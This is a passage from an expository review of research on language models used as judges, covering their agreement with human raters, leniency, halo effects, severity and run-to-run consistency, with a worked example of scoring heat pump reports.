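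The judge and the person need to be compared with the same target because an average is easier to match than one individual's scores. If one rater dislikes short answers, that lowers the rater's agreement with everyone else, but it has only a third of the weight in an average of three. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three people, the correlation on task quality rose from 0.42 to 0.52. This is higher than the 0.47 between two individual people, but it doesn't show that the judges agree with people better than people agree with each other, because the judges had an easier target.

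Converting the angles back to correlations gives the same 88, 58 and 66 percent of the human level, so they are not additional evidence. They are useful mainly because they come from a comparison in which both sides had the same target.

### What the judge can check

The result for hallucinations was much closer to the result for linguistic acceptability than to the one for task quality. This is surprising because looking for unsupported content seems like factual scoring.

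One possible explanation is that the judge had no source or reference answer to check facts against. The prompt contained the question, the answer and an instruction not to browse. A judge can often tell whether an answer does what the question asks by comparing the two. But to check the interest rate of a regional savings scheme, it can only rely on what it learned in training. The same model might do well at finding unsupported claims if it had the sources.

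A second dataset in the same study, of answers to community health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, fits this explanation. One criterion was accuracy, which the prompt defined as whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct from general knowledge. Across up to 40 judges, including specially trained versions, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.11 for accuracy, 0.08 for clarity, 0.10 for helpfulness and 0.12 for completeness. The judges were therefore not noticeably better on the criterion labelled "accuracy" than on the others. The human ratings were pooled, so these correlations can't be compared with how well the human raters agreed with each other.

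Checkability doesn't fully explain the differences between criteria. Linguistic acceptability had the lowest share of the human level, even though a judge can check whether a sentence is grammatical. The judges may know less about natural usage in these languages than native speakers do. The study also has only one objective criterion, and its authors say that ambiguous questions or noisy ratings could account for some of the difference. Experiments that remove the evidence from otherwise identical tasks test the effect of checkability more directly.

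Vaugrante and Hagendorff found 96.5 percent accuracy in the opposite situation, a marking task in which the judge had the correct answer. The judges only had to decide whether it matched the answer Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The 60 judge setups combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, and even the worst setup reached 92.7 percent.

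However, the judges' own majority verdicts served as the answer key for 553 of the 600 answers, so any mistake that nearly all of them shared counted as correct. The researchers settled the other 47 by hand, and on those the judges were right 64.4 percent of the time. These were the hardest cases by design, so 64.4 percent is not a fair estimate of overall accuracy.

Judges often have no reference answer but could work one out. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test judges in this situation. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning,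 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the correct answer.

The models judged about as accurately overall as they solved the problems themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6 percent of the problems and judged 64.3 percent of the pairs correctly. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent and judged 56.6 percent correctly. But the two rates differed widely within subjects. In coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88 percent of the problems but judged only 64 percent of the pairs correctly. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59 percent and judged 75 percent correctly.

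OpenAI's o3-mini judged 70.6 percent of JudgeBench pairs correctly at its low reasoning setting and 80.9 percent at its high one. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's marking task, accuracy barely changed, from 96.4 percent with low reasoning effort to 96.5 percent with the default. The models and tasks differ, but a likely reason is that extra reasoning helps a judge find the right answer, which is of little use when the prompt already contains it.

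The best models have since become much better at JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues found in spring 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with its labels about 96 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B agreed only 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The choice of judge therefore matters far more here than when the prompt includes the correct answer.

The claim stage of the heat pump pipeline gives the judge the text of each cited source. This is closer to marking with a reference answer, although a long web page is harder to use than a short exam solution. Asking the judge to find invented facts in the report without any sources would be closer to the hallucination criterion, and the scores would deserve much less trust.

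### Subjective tasks on which judges do well

Judges can come close to people on some subjective tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten models also rated short sentences for sentiment (how positive or negative they were) and toxicity (how offensive they were). Ten people had rated each of the 501 sentiment sentences, and 15 had rated each of the 521 toxicity sentences. The researchers combined each model with three prompts and four rating scales, then converted all the scores to a 1-to-7 scale.

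On average, a judge's mean score was 0.11 points away from the human mean. This understates the judges' error on individual sentences, because ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. The average error per sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. People also disagreed more about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for many raters) of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for sentiment.

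The judges still did better than Perspective and Detoxify, two widely used toxicity classifiers. The judges' mean toxicity score was off by 0.16 points, while Perspective's was 0.82 points too low and Detoxify's was 1.03 points too low.

These results are not directly comparable to those for the Indian-language answers. The target here was the average rating from 10 or 15 people, which is much easier to match than one person's rating. Rating the tone of a single sentence is also simpler than rating the clarity of a twelve-page report.

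The MT-Bench results are another reason not to conclude that judges are generally poor at subjective scoring. Human voters there agreed with each other 63 percent of the time with ties counted, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. That is in the middle of the range for Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, so many of those judges agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other.

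The format and language may explain part of the difference. MT-Bench uses pairwise comparisons in English, while Mukherjee and colleagues used direct ratings of answers in Indian languages. Watts and colleagues found that models and people agreed fairly well on pairwise comparisons in Indian languages, but less well on direct ratings, especially in Bengali and Odia. A good MT-Bench result may therefore not carry over to subjective scoring in other languages.

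### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two equally accurate judges can make different mistakes. The table combines Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results for both tasks. The rating error is the average error per sentence across sentiment and toxicity. The last column gives leniency, their term for the share of a judge's marking errors in which it accepted a wrong answer.

| Judge | Rating error (points) | Marking accuracy | Leniency |
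|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 0.51 | 97.9% | 43.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.46 | 97.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.49 | 97.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 97.0% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.46 | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.55 | 96.4% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 96.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 96.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.50 | 95.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.47 | 94.1% | 97.2% |

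GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, but most of GLM's errors were wrong answers it accepted, while more than half of DeepSeek's were right answers it rejected.

The effect on scores is smaller than the leniency figures because those figures are shares of a small number of errors. Each model gave about 3,600 verdicts. GLM accepted about 105 wrong answers and rejected 16 right ones, which raised the overall pass rate by 2.5 percentage points. DeepSeek accepted 57 wrong answers and rejected 72 right ones, which lowered it by 0.4 points. If a team scored two equally good agents, one with GLM and the other with DeepSeek, the one scored by GLM would seem about 3 points better.

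A judge's leniency matters more when a stage is meant to catch errors. If the judge wrongly accepts a claim in the claim stage, nobody looks at that unsupported statement again, but a person can review a claim it wrongly rejects. A team might reasonably prefer a judge that rejects too many claims, even if it is slightly less accurate.

Leniency also depends on the prompt. With the shortest prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most accurate of the ten models, at 98.1 percent, and 83 percent of its errors were wrong acceptances. With the longest prompt, its accuracy fell to 93.7 percent and only 29 percent of its errors were wrong acceptances. The long prompt tells the judge to reject an answer if the reasoning behind it contains a critical error, even when the final result is correct. Some of the judgments counted as errors may therefore have come from following this instruction.

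Norman and colleagues found two pairwise judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased toward one position. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125.

Position bias also differed between preference and correctness tasks. Swapping the two answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 8 percent of pairs in MT-Bench, which tests preference, and 25 percent in JudgeBench, which tests correctness. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 13 and 38 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, about 2 percent compared with 4. Weaker judges probably relied on position when they couldn't tell which answer was correct. A team that measures position bias only on preference questions could badly underestimate it for factual ones.

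### Whether the best judge for one job is best for the other

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison between preference and correctness, using 21 judges. They tested the judges on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, labelled by human preference, and the 350 pairs from JudgeBench, labelled by objective correctness. They also used 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models (models that score another model's outputs during its training). RewardBench combines earlier datasets on chat, safety and reasoning. Some of its pairs have an objectively correct choice, such as working code over code with a bug, while others depend more on preference.

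Raw agreement was higher than kappa on all three benchmarks, by an average of 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, so the formula for kappa becomes

κ = 2p_o − 1

and the gap, p_o − κ, is 1 − p_o. In other words, the gap is simply the judge's error rate. The published figures are close to this on RewardBench, where GPT-4o agreed with 88.3 percent of the labels. The formula gives a kappa of 0.77, and the reported value is 0.745. A small average gap on RewardBench therefore mostly means that the judges made few mistakes. On MT-Bench, the handling of ties probably adds to the gap.

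Some judges ranked very differently on the three benchmarks. The table gives kappa, with the judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
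| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Norman and colleagues give the largest change in a judge's rank as 14 places in their abstract and 15 in their results. The kappas support 15, since Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The researchers also write that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, because their figures put Claude Opus 4.6 fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind third place. Both judges were still clearly strong on all three.

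Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, about 0.50 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench. So a judge's rank on JudgeBench predicts its rank on RewardBench well, but its rank on MT-Bench predicts its rank on the other two only weakly.

Part of this weakness is probably noise. The kappas span only 0.135 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.604 on JudgeBench, so a tiny difference on MT-Bench can move a judge several places. The reasoning settings may also have affected the rankings. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning in several models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to keep the conditions similar. They list no such limit for MiniMax M2.7, which ranked 12 places higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. With full reasoning, some of the other models might have done better on JudgeBench.

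Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results show even less connection between the two jobs. Across the ten models in their table, the rank correlation between rating error and marking accuracy is about zero. gpt-oss 120b was the best at marking and the second worst at rating. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the worst at marking but among the better models at rating. It was marking another Google model's answers, and the researchers suggest that something like self-preference could explain why it marked them too leniently. But most differences between the models were small, and the order changed with the prompt and scale. Five models came first in at least one setup for sentiment, and six for toxicity.

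One model can still be a good choice for both jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were near the top on both preference and correctness, and Kimi K3 had the second-highest marking accuracy and tied for the lowest rating error. But a judge that does well on one kind of task may not do equally well on the other.

If a team can test candidate judges on only one kind of task, factual scoring without a reference answer is probably the better choice, because the models differ most there. Claude Opus 4.6, chosen for its JudgeBench result, would be only 0.02 of kappa below the best judge on MT-Bench, while Llama 3.3 70B, chosen for coming fifth on MT-Bench, would be 0.59 below the best on JudgeBench. A good JudgeBench result can't show whether a judge's ratings match the tastes of a particular group of readers, so the team needs ratings from those readers to check that.

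## Experiments on whether judges follow the criteria and keep them apart

A judge that gives several scores must apply each criterion as written and keep it separate from the others. If it gives a report extra points for accuracy because the prose is clear, the accuracy score partly measures clarity. This is a halo effect, in which one quality or a general impression influences the scores for other qualities. Psychologists first described it in human raters. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) collects evidence that LLM judges often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, and that they replace the definitions in the prompt with their own.

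### How one score influences another

Each token a language model writes depends on the text before it. When a judge gives several scores in one response, the earlier scores can therefore shift the later ones closer to their own values, an effect called anchoring.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, tested whether GPT-4 keeps criteria apart, using SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Experts had rated the summaries on coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (factual agreement with the article), fluency and relevance. GPT-4 gave all four scores in one response, starting with coherence. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts, so it was giving almost the same score for both criteria.

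Anchoring may not explain the whole difference. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores. In a more direct test, the researchers moved the coherence score to different positions in GPT-3.5's response. Scoring other criteria first made the coherence scores only slightly worse. Their rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last.

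A general impression can affect every score even when the judge scores each criterion in a separate call. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 about one criterion per prompt, also on SummEval. Most correlations between its scores for different criteria were still significantly higher than those between the experts' scores. Its explanation for a fluency rating might also comment on other qualities. The researchers then designed 18 kinds of edits, each meant to lower only one quality and any broader qualities that include it. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower a summary's score for grammar but not for factual accuracy. Even GPT-4 confused criteria in these tests.

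Part of this general impression may come from how predictable the wording is. Stureborg and colleagues measured each summary's perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence averaged a perplexity of 5.3, while those it rated 2 averaged 8.2. When experts gave the same ratings, the averages were 6.4 and 6.8. GPT-4's consistency ratings showed the same pattern more weakly, so predictable wording may have raised a summary's score even on the factual criterion.

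### Overall verdicts that follow style

Many evaluations also ask the judge for an overall verdict. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined how judges combine stated criteria into that verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The judge had to state a preference on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. The prompt didn't rank the criteria by importance.

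Averaged over four judges, a model's overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with its style score, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. The researchers also altered the answers of the best-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13 percent, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 percent. Sarcasm is a larger change, because it affects the whole answer and the false fact may affect only one sentence. But 13 percent is a small penalty for an error that can make an answer useless.

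The 0.999 figure describes whole models, whose scores each average many verdicts. In a follow-up, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at individual verdicts on the same benchmark. They tried to predict each one from the judge's own criterion scores:

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

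They also tried an equation that included squares and products of the scores. The better of the two equations failed to explain 26 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 45 percent in GPT-3.5's and up to 90 percent in DeepSeek-R1-32B's with reasoning turned off. Once the benchmark's usual method had converted the verdicts into a ranking, the criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variation. A ranking can therefore look consistent with the criteria even when the judge's verdicts often depart from its own criterion scores.

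In the follow-up, scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. This doesn't prove a halo effect, because a capable model tends to write answers that are both more correct and more complete, so an unbiased judge's scores would also rise together. Measuring a halo effect requires removing this real connection or comparing the judge's scores with those people gave the same texts.

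### Halo in recent judges

Sunkavalli's essay audit of August 2026 tried both approaches, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. The judges scored each Brazilian essay three times, each time rating five writing skills in one response. A statistical model predicted every score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the skill. The halo figure is the average correlation between the prediction errors for different skills. It rises if a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument.

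The halo figures averaged 0.26 but differed widely between judges. The six Claude models had figures between 0.15 and 0.22, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 0.49. Price did not reliably predict a judge's figure, since Llama 4 Maverick, one of the cheaper judges, had 0.16.

To find out whether these figures were high, Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained people who had rated two sets of English essays. Their pooled figure was 0.15, and the judges exceeded it by just enough to pass the planned test. But this compared different essays, languages and rating criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges rate the English essays on the same skills as the people had, and analyzed everyone's scores together. The result reversed:

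| Essay set | Judges' range | Judges' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The people's scores were the same in both analyses, but their halo figures rose from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. Only the calibration (how the model estimated essay quality) had changed. Sunkavalli therefore warns against comparing halo figures from studies with different calibrations or rating criteria, and considers it unresolved whether judges have more halo than people.

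The second analysis may even favor the judges. It estimates an essay's quality from the scores of eleven judges and two people, so the estimate mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A person who honestly rates the whole essay higher than the judges do will then appear to have a strong halo.

Recent judges still seem much better at separating criteria than GPT-4 was in 2024. Without adjusting for essay quality, correlations between the Brazilian skill scores averaged 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and 0.64 for the human scores. These differences are much smaller than GPT-4's gap between 0.979 and 0.315, although essay skills may be more closely related than coherence and factual consistency.

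### Whether judges apply a criterion as written

A judge can keep its criteria apart and still apply each one too harshly. The twelve judges in the audit differed widely in severity on the Brazilian essays, even though they all received the same official criteria. On the English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1 percent. Eleven judges will cover a wider range than two people, but even after adjusting for this, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the two people.

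Severity also depends on how the evaluator asks for scores. When Sunkavalli requested one overall score instead of five skill scores for the same Brazilian essays, some judges' severity changed by as much as 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing only the rating scale could shift the measured bias in ratings by up to 0.93 points.

Switching to a newer model changed severity in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons, and in no consistent direction:

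| Change of judge | Change in average essay score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to shift. A team can detect such shifts by having both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays would be enough to detect four of these five changes at least 86 percent of the time, while the 19-point change would take about 100.

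Judges can also miss small changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether judges keep their verdicts when an edit preserves the relevant meaning, and change them when a small edit alters it. The judges scored 0.945 on keeping verdicts but only 0.319 on changing them. They noticed when an edit made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that made it more certain. In a heat pump report, they would be more likely to notice "some models" becoming "most models" than "may cut bills" becoming "will cut bills". This is a serious weakness for claim checking, because a report may state a claim with more certainty than its source does.

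*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests whether seven judges follow the direction of the rubric's scale, which sets whether a high number means good or bad. Of the four SummEval criteria, consistency is the factual one, and six of the seven judges had their smallest shortfall on it and their largest on coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest shortfall on consistency.

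### Noticing a quality and giving it weight

Two judges may prefer different answers because they notice different qualities, or because they notice the same qualities but value them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by having 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. The judges assessed each attribute in a separate call and saw each pair in both orders.

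One pair of answers gave advice on home workouts. Nineteen judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better, but all of them found answer B more specific. All 18 judges whose verdicts on insight didn't depend on the order of the answers found answer A more insightful.

Judges often agreed on individual attributes even when they chose different overall winners. After two judges with severe position bias were excluded, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9 percent when they chose different winners. If each judge's overall preference had decided all its attribute verdicts, judges who chose different winners would have disagreed on attributes far more often. However, the figures exclude verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and some attributes, such as humor and verbosity, describe an answer but are weak measures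 of its quality.

Judges agreed much less on the attributes that matter most for factual scoring. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy 64.2 percent of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. They may have chosen different winners because they disagreed about the facts, or each judge may have considered an answer more accurate because it already preferred that answer, which is a halo effect. The agreement rates are consistent with either explanation.

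Cao and colleagues also estimated how much each attribute counted toward a judge's overall verdicts. Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between two halves of the data, but the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. An overall score from a single judge therefore reflects that judge's weights, which may differ from the priorities of the team using it.

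### A fluent but false report

Suppose two agents each write a report on heat pumps with 40 cited claims. The first report is accurate but dull, and its sources support 34 of the claims. The second is polished, but its sources support only 28. For instance, the second report states that heat pumps "will not disturb the neighbors", but the source it cites only describes the noise of a single model under test conditions.

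The judge accepts every supported claim. It also accepts 1 of the 6 unsupported claims in the plain report and 6 of the 12 in the polished one, because it misses how far the confident wording goes beyond the sources.

In the rating stage, the plain report deserves 3 out of 5 for clarity and 4 for usefulness, and the judge gives it those scores. The polished report deserves its 5 for clarity but only 2 for usefulness, because an owner who trusted it could buy the wrong system. The judge likes the prose and gives it 4 for usefulness. To calculate a total, the team averages clarity and usefulness, converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, and gives it the same weight as the percentage of supported claims:

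| | Plain report: deserved | Plain report: judged | Polished report: deserved | Polished report: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 85 | 87.5 | 70 | 85 |
| Quality | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Total | 73.75 | 75 | 66.25 | 86.25 |

The polished report should lose by 7.5 points but wins by 11.25. It gains 15 undeserved points in the claim stage and 25 in the rating stage.

### Separate calls and separate conversations

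The simplest remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call, each in a new conversation. If the evaluator asks about clarity and then usefulness in the same chat, the clarity score remains in the model's context and can still anchor the usefulness score.

Sunkavalli tested separate calls with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays. The median halo figure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was small and exploratory, and didn't include the more capable models. Some halo probably remains because the judge still reads the same essay each time and can form the same general impression. If separate calls also removed half of the usefulness error in the heat pump example, the polished report would get 3 instead of 4 for usefulness. Its total would fall to 80, which is still higher than the plain report's 75.

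Separate calls don't necessarily make individual scores more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash apply rubrics to nine sets of human-labeled texts, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric in a single call. Accuracy clearly differed in only 4 of the 27 comparisons. Two of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and both favored the single call. On essays by English learners, the single call raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy by about 6 points.

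Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy but not halo. If two methods make equally many errors, the one whose errors all favor the same essays will distort a combined score more. Separate calls may therefore be worthwhile even when accuracy stays the same. They needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judge reasons and writes an explanation for each criterion either way.

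Judging each criterion in a separate call may make little difference to a simple ranking. In the 2025 follow-up on Arena-Hard-Auto, separate calls changed the raw scores considerably but kept the models in the same order. They also slightly increased the bias in one of the crossed experiments on self-preference.

Evaluators can also limit what the judge sees. The claim stage of the heat pump pipeline shows the judge one claim and its source, so an elegant introduction elsewhere in the report can't influence the verdict, though the wording of the claim still can. Restating claims in neutral language before checking them might help, but it could also hide an error by changing the report's "will cut bills" back to the source's "may cut bills".

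### Fixed weights and program checks

A team can collect separate scores from the judge and combine them with its own formula, instead of asking for an overall score. This stops the judge from giving style more weight than correctness without the team noticing. The closest evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights from labeled examples. Average agreement with the labels on new examples rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved.

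They also compared this method with a prompt that listed the six most important attributes and let the judge weigh them. With the same six attributes, calculated weights did better for three of four judges and almost as well for the fourth. But when the weights were learned from only 32 labels per dataset, Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the labels slightly less often than it had without any adjustment.

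These weights came from data, so the results don't show that weights chosen by hand would work as well. Fixed weights also can't correct the scores that go into the formula. The heat pump team used a fixed formula, and the polished report still won. Even a rule requiring at least 80 percent of claims to be supported wouldn't have excluded it, because the judge gave it 85 percent.

The team doesn't need a judge for instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required table. Polished prose won't affect the program's result, and using a program also prevents the favoritism that Pombal and colleagues found in judges even on verifiable criteria. In the heat pump evaluation, a program could confirm that the report has a table of prices, but it couldn't check whether the prices are right. A search for the word "noise" would accept a report that mentions noise once and gives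 no information about it.

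## Repeated-run studies: when a judge agrees with itself

A judge's scores are of little use if the same report would get a different score tomorrow. But researchers use "consistency" for several different things, and a judge can have one kind without the others. Suppose a judge compares two heat pump reports and prefers A to B. Four kinds of consistency are then possible:

- Repeat consistency: the judge still prefers A when it receives exactly the same prompt again.
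- Order consistency: it still prefers A when B comes first in the prompt.
- Wording consistency: it still prefers A when the evaluator rephrases the instructions without changing their meaning.
- Transitivity: if it also prefers B to a third report, C, then it prefers A to C.

None of these requires the verdict to be right. A judge that always prefers the longest report passes all four tests.

### Identical prompts, different verdicts

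Evaluators usually try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether this works on a commercial cloud service. Each judge assessed the same Arena-Hard answers from ten models in ten separate runs.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9 percent of comparisons. The verdict never changed on 87.5 percent of comparisons. The rest were close cases, on which two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. The average disagreement rate was 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari didn't turn off caching, so the true rates may be higher, and some of Haiku's stability may come from stored responses. The verdicts probably vary because the arithmetic on shared servers changes slightly with the other requests they are handling,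 but the study didn't test this.

Most of this variation averaged out. Every judge put the same model first in all ten runs, and Gemini's top three and top five never changed. Sonnet's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs because some models were nearly tied. Even with a perfectly repeatable judge, Arena-Hard's 500 questions would have been too few to statistically separate most neighboring models.

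Repeatability can differ between factual and subjective scoring. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with normal sampling. The tasks included deciding whether a summary agreed with its source article and choosing the better conversation on MT-Bench. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Summary agrees with source | Better conversation |
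|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three judges were more repeatable on the factual task. Even Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61 percent of the time.

*MÖVE* shows the effect on a published leaderboard. Its GPT-4o Mini judge scored 200 samples per task ten times, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, with the narrowest for factual correctness. These widths are small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models.

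### Swapping the order and ranking a whole set

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question.

SAGE has two measures. Local inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the verdicts for the two orders contradict each other:

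local inconsistency = contradictory pairs / 15

A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a contradiction. Because the judge runs at its default temperature, this measure reflects both position bias and random variation.

Global inconsistency is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. It is meant to detect cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits a cycle, so a candidate's standing depends on which opponents it faces. An earlier paper, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), looked for such cycles among sets of three chat models, some with similar win rates and some with very different ones.

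Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges on an easy and a hard version of SAGE. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are close in quality.

| Judge | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
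| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Inconsistency roughly tripled when the answers were close. According to the abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the figure for GPT-5-Chat in the results is 44 percent.

The global measure adds little to the local one. Each contradictory pair needs at least one changed verdict, so Gemini's local rate of 0.250 accounts for 0.250 × 15 = 3.75 of its 4.08 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, the figure is 6.54 of 6.70. Most of these judges' global inconsistency therefore comes from contradictions between the two orders, with little sign of further cycles.

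Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. A judge might compare reports A and B on the quality of their price data, then B and C on readability. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This cut local inconsistency by 16.1 percent and global inconsistency by 11.0 percent. The improvement supports their explanation, but a 16.1 percent cut would only lower a local rate of 0.40 to about 0.34.

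The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged answers to 50 questions. People were also much less consistent on the hard version, and took an average of 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3. However, different people judged the two orders of each pair, so that nobody would be influenced by remembering an earlier verdict. The human local rate of 0.332 therefore measures disagreement between people, while the judges' rates measure disagreement within one model. Pooling several people's verdicts can also create cycles even if each person is perfectly consistent. The results are good evidence that human labels for close answers are noisy, but they don't show that Gemini is more consistent than a typical person.

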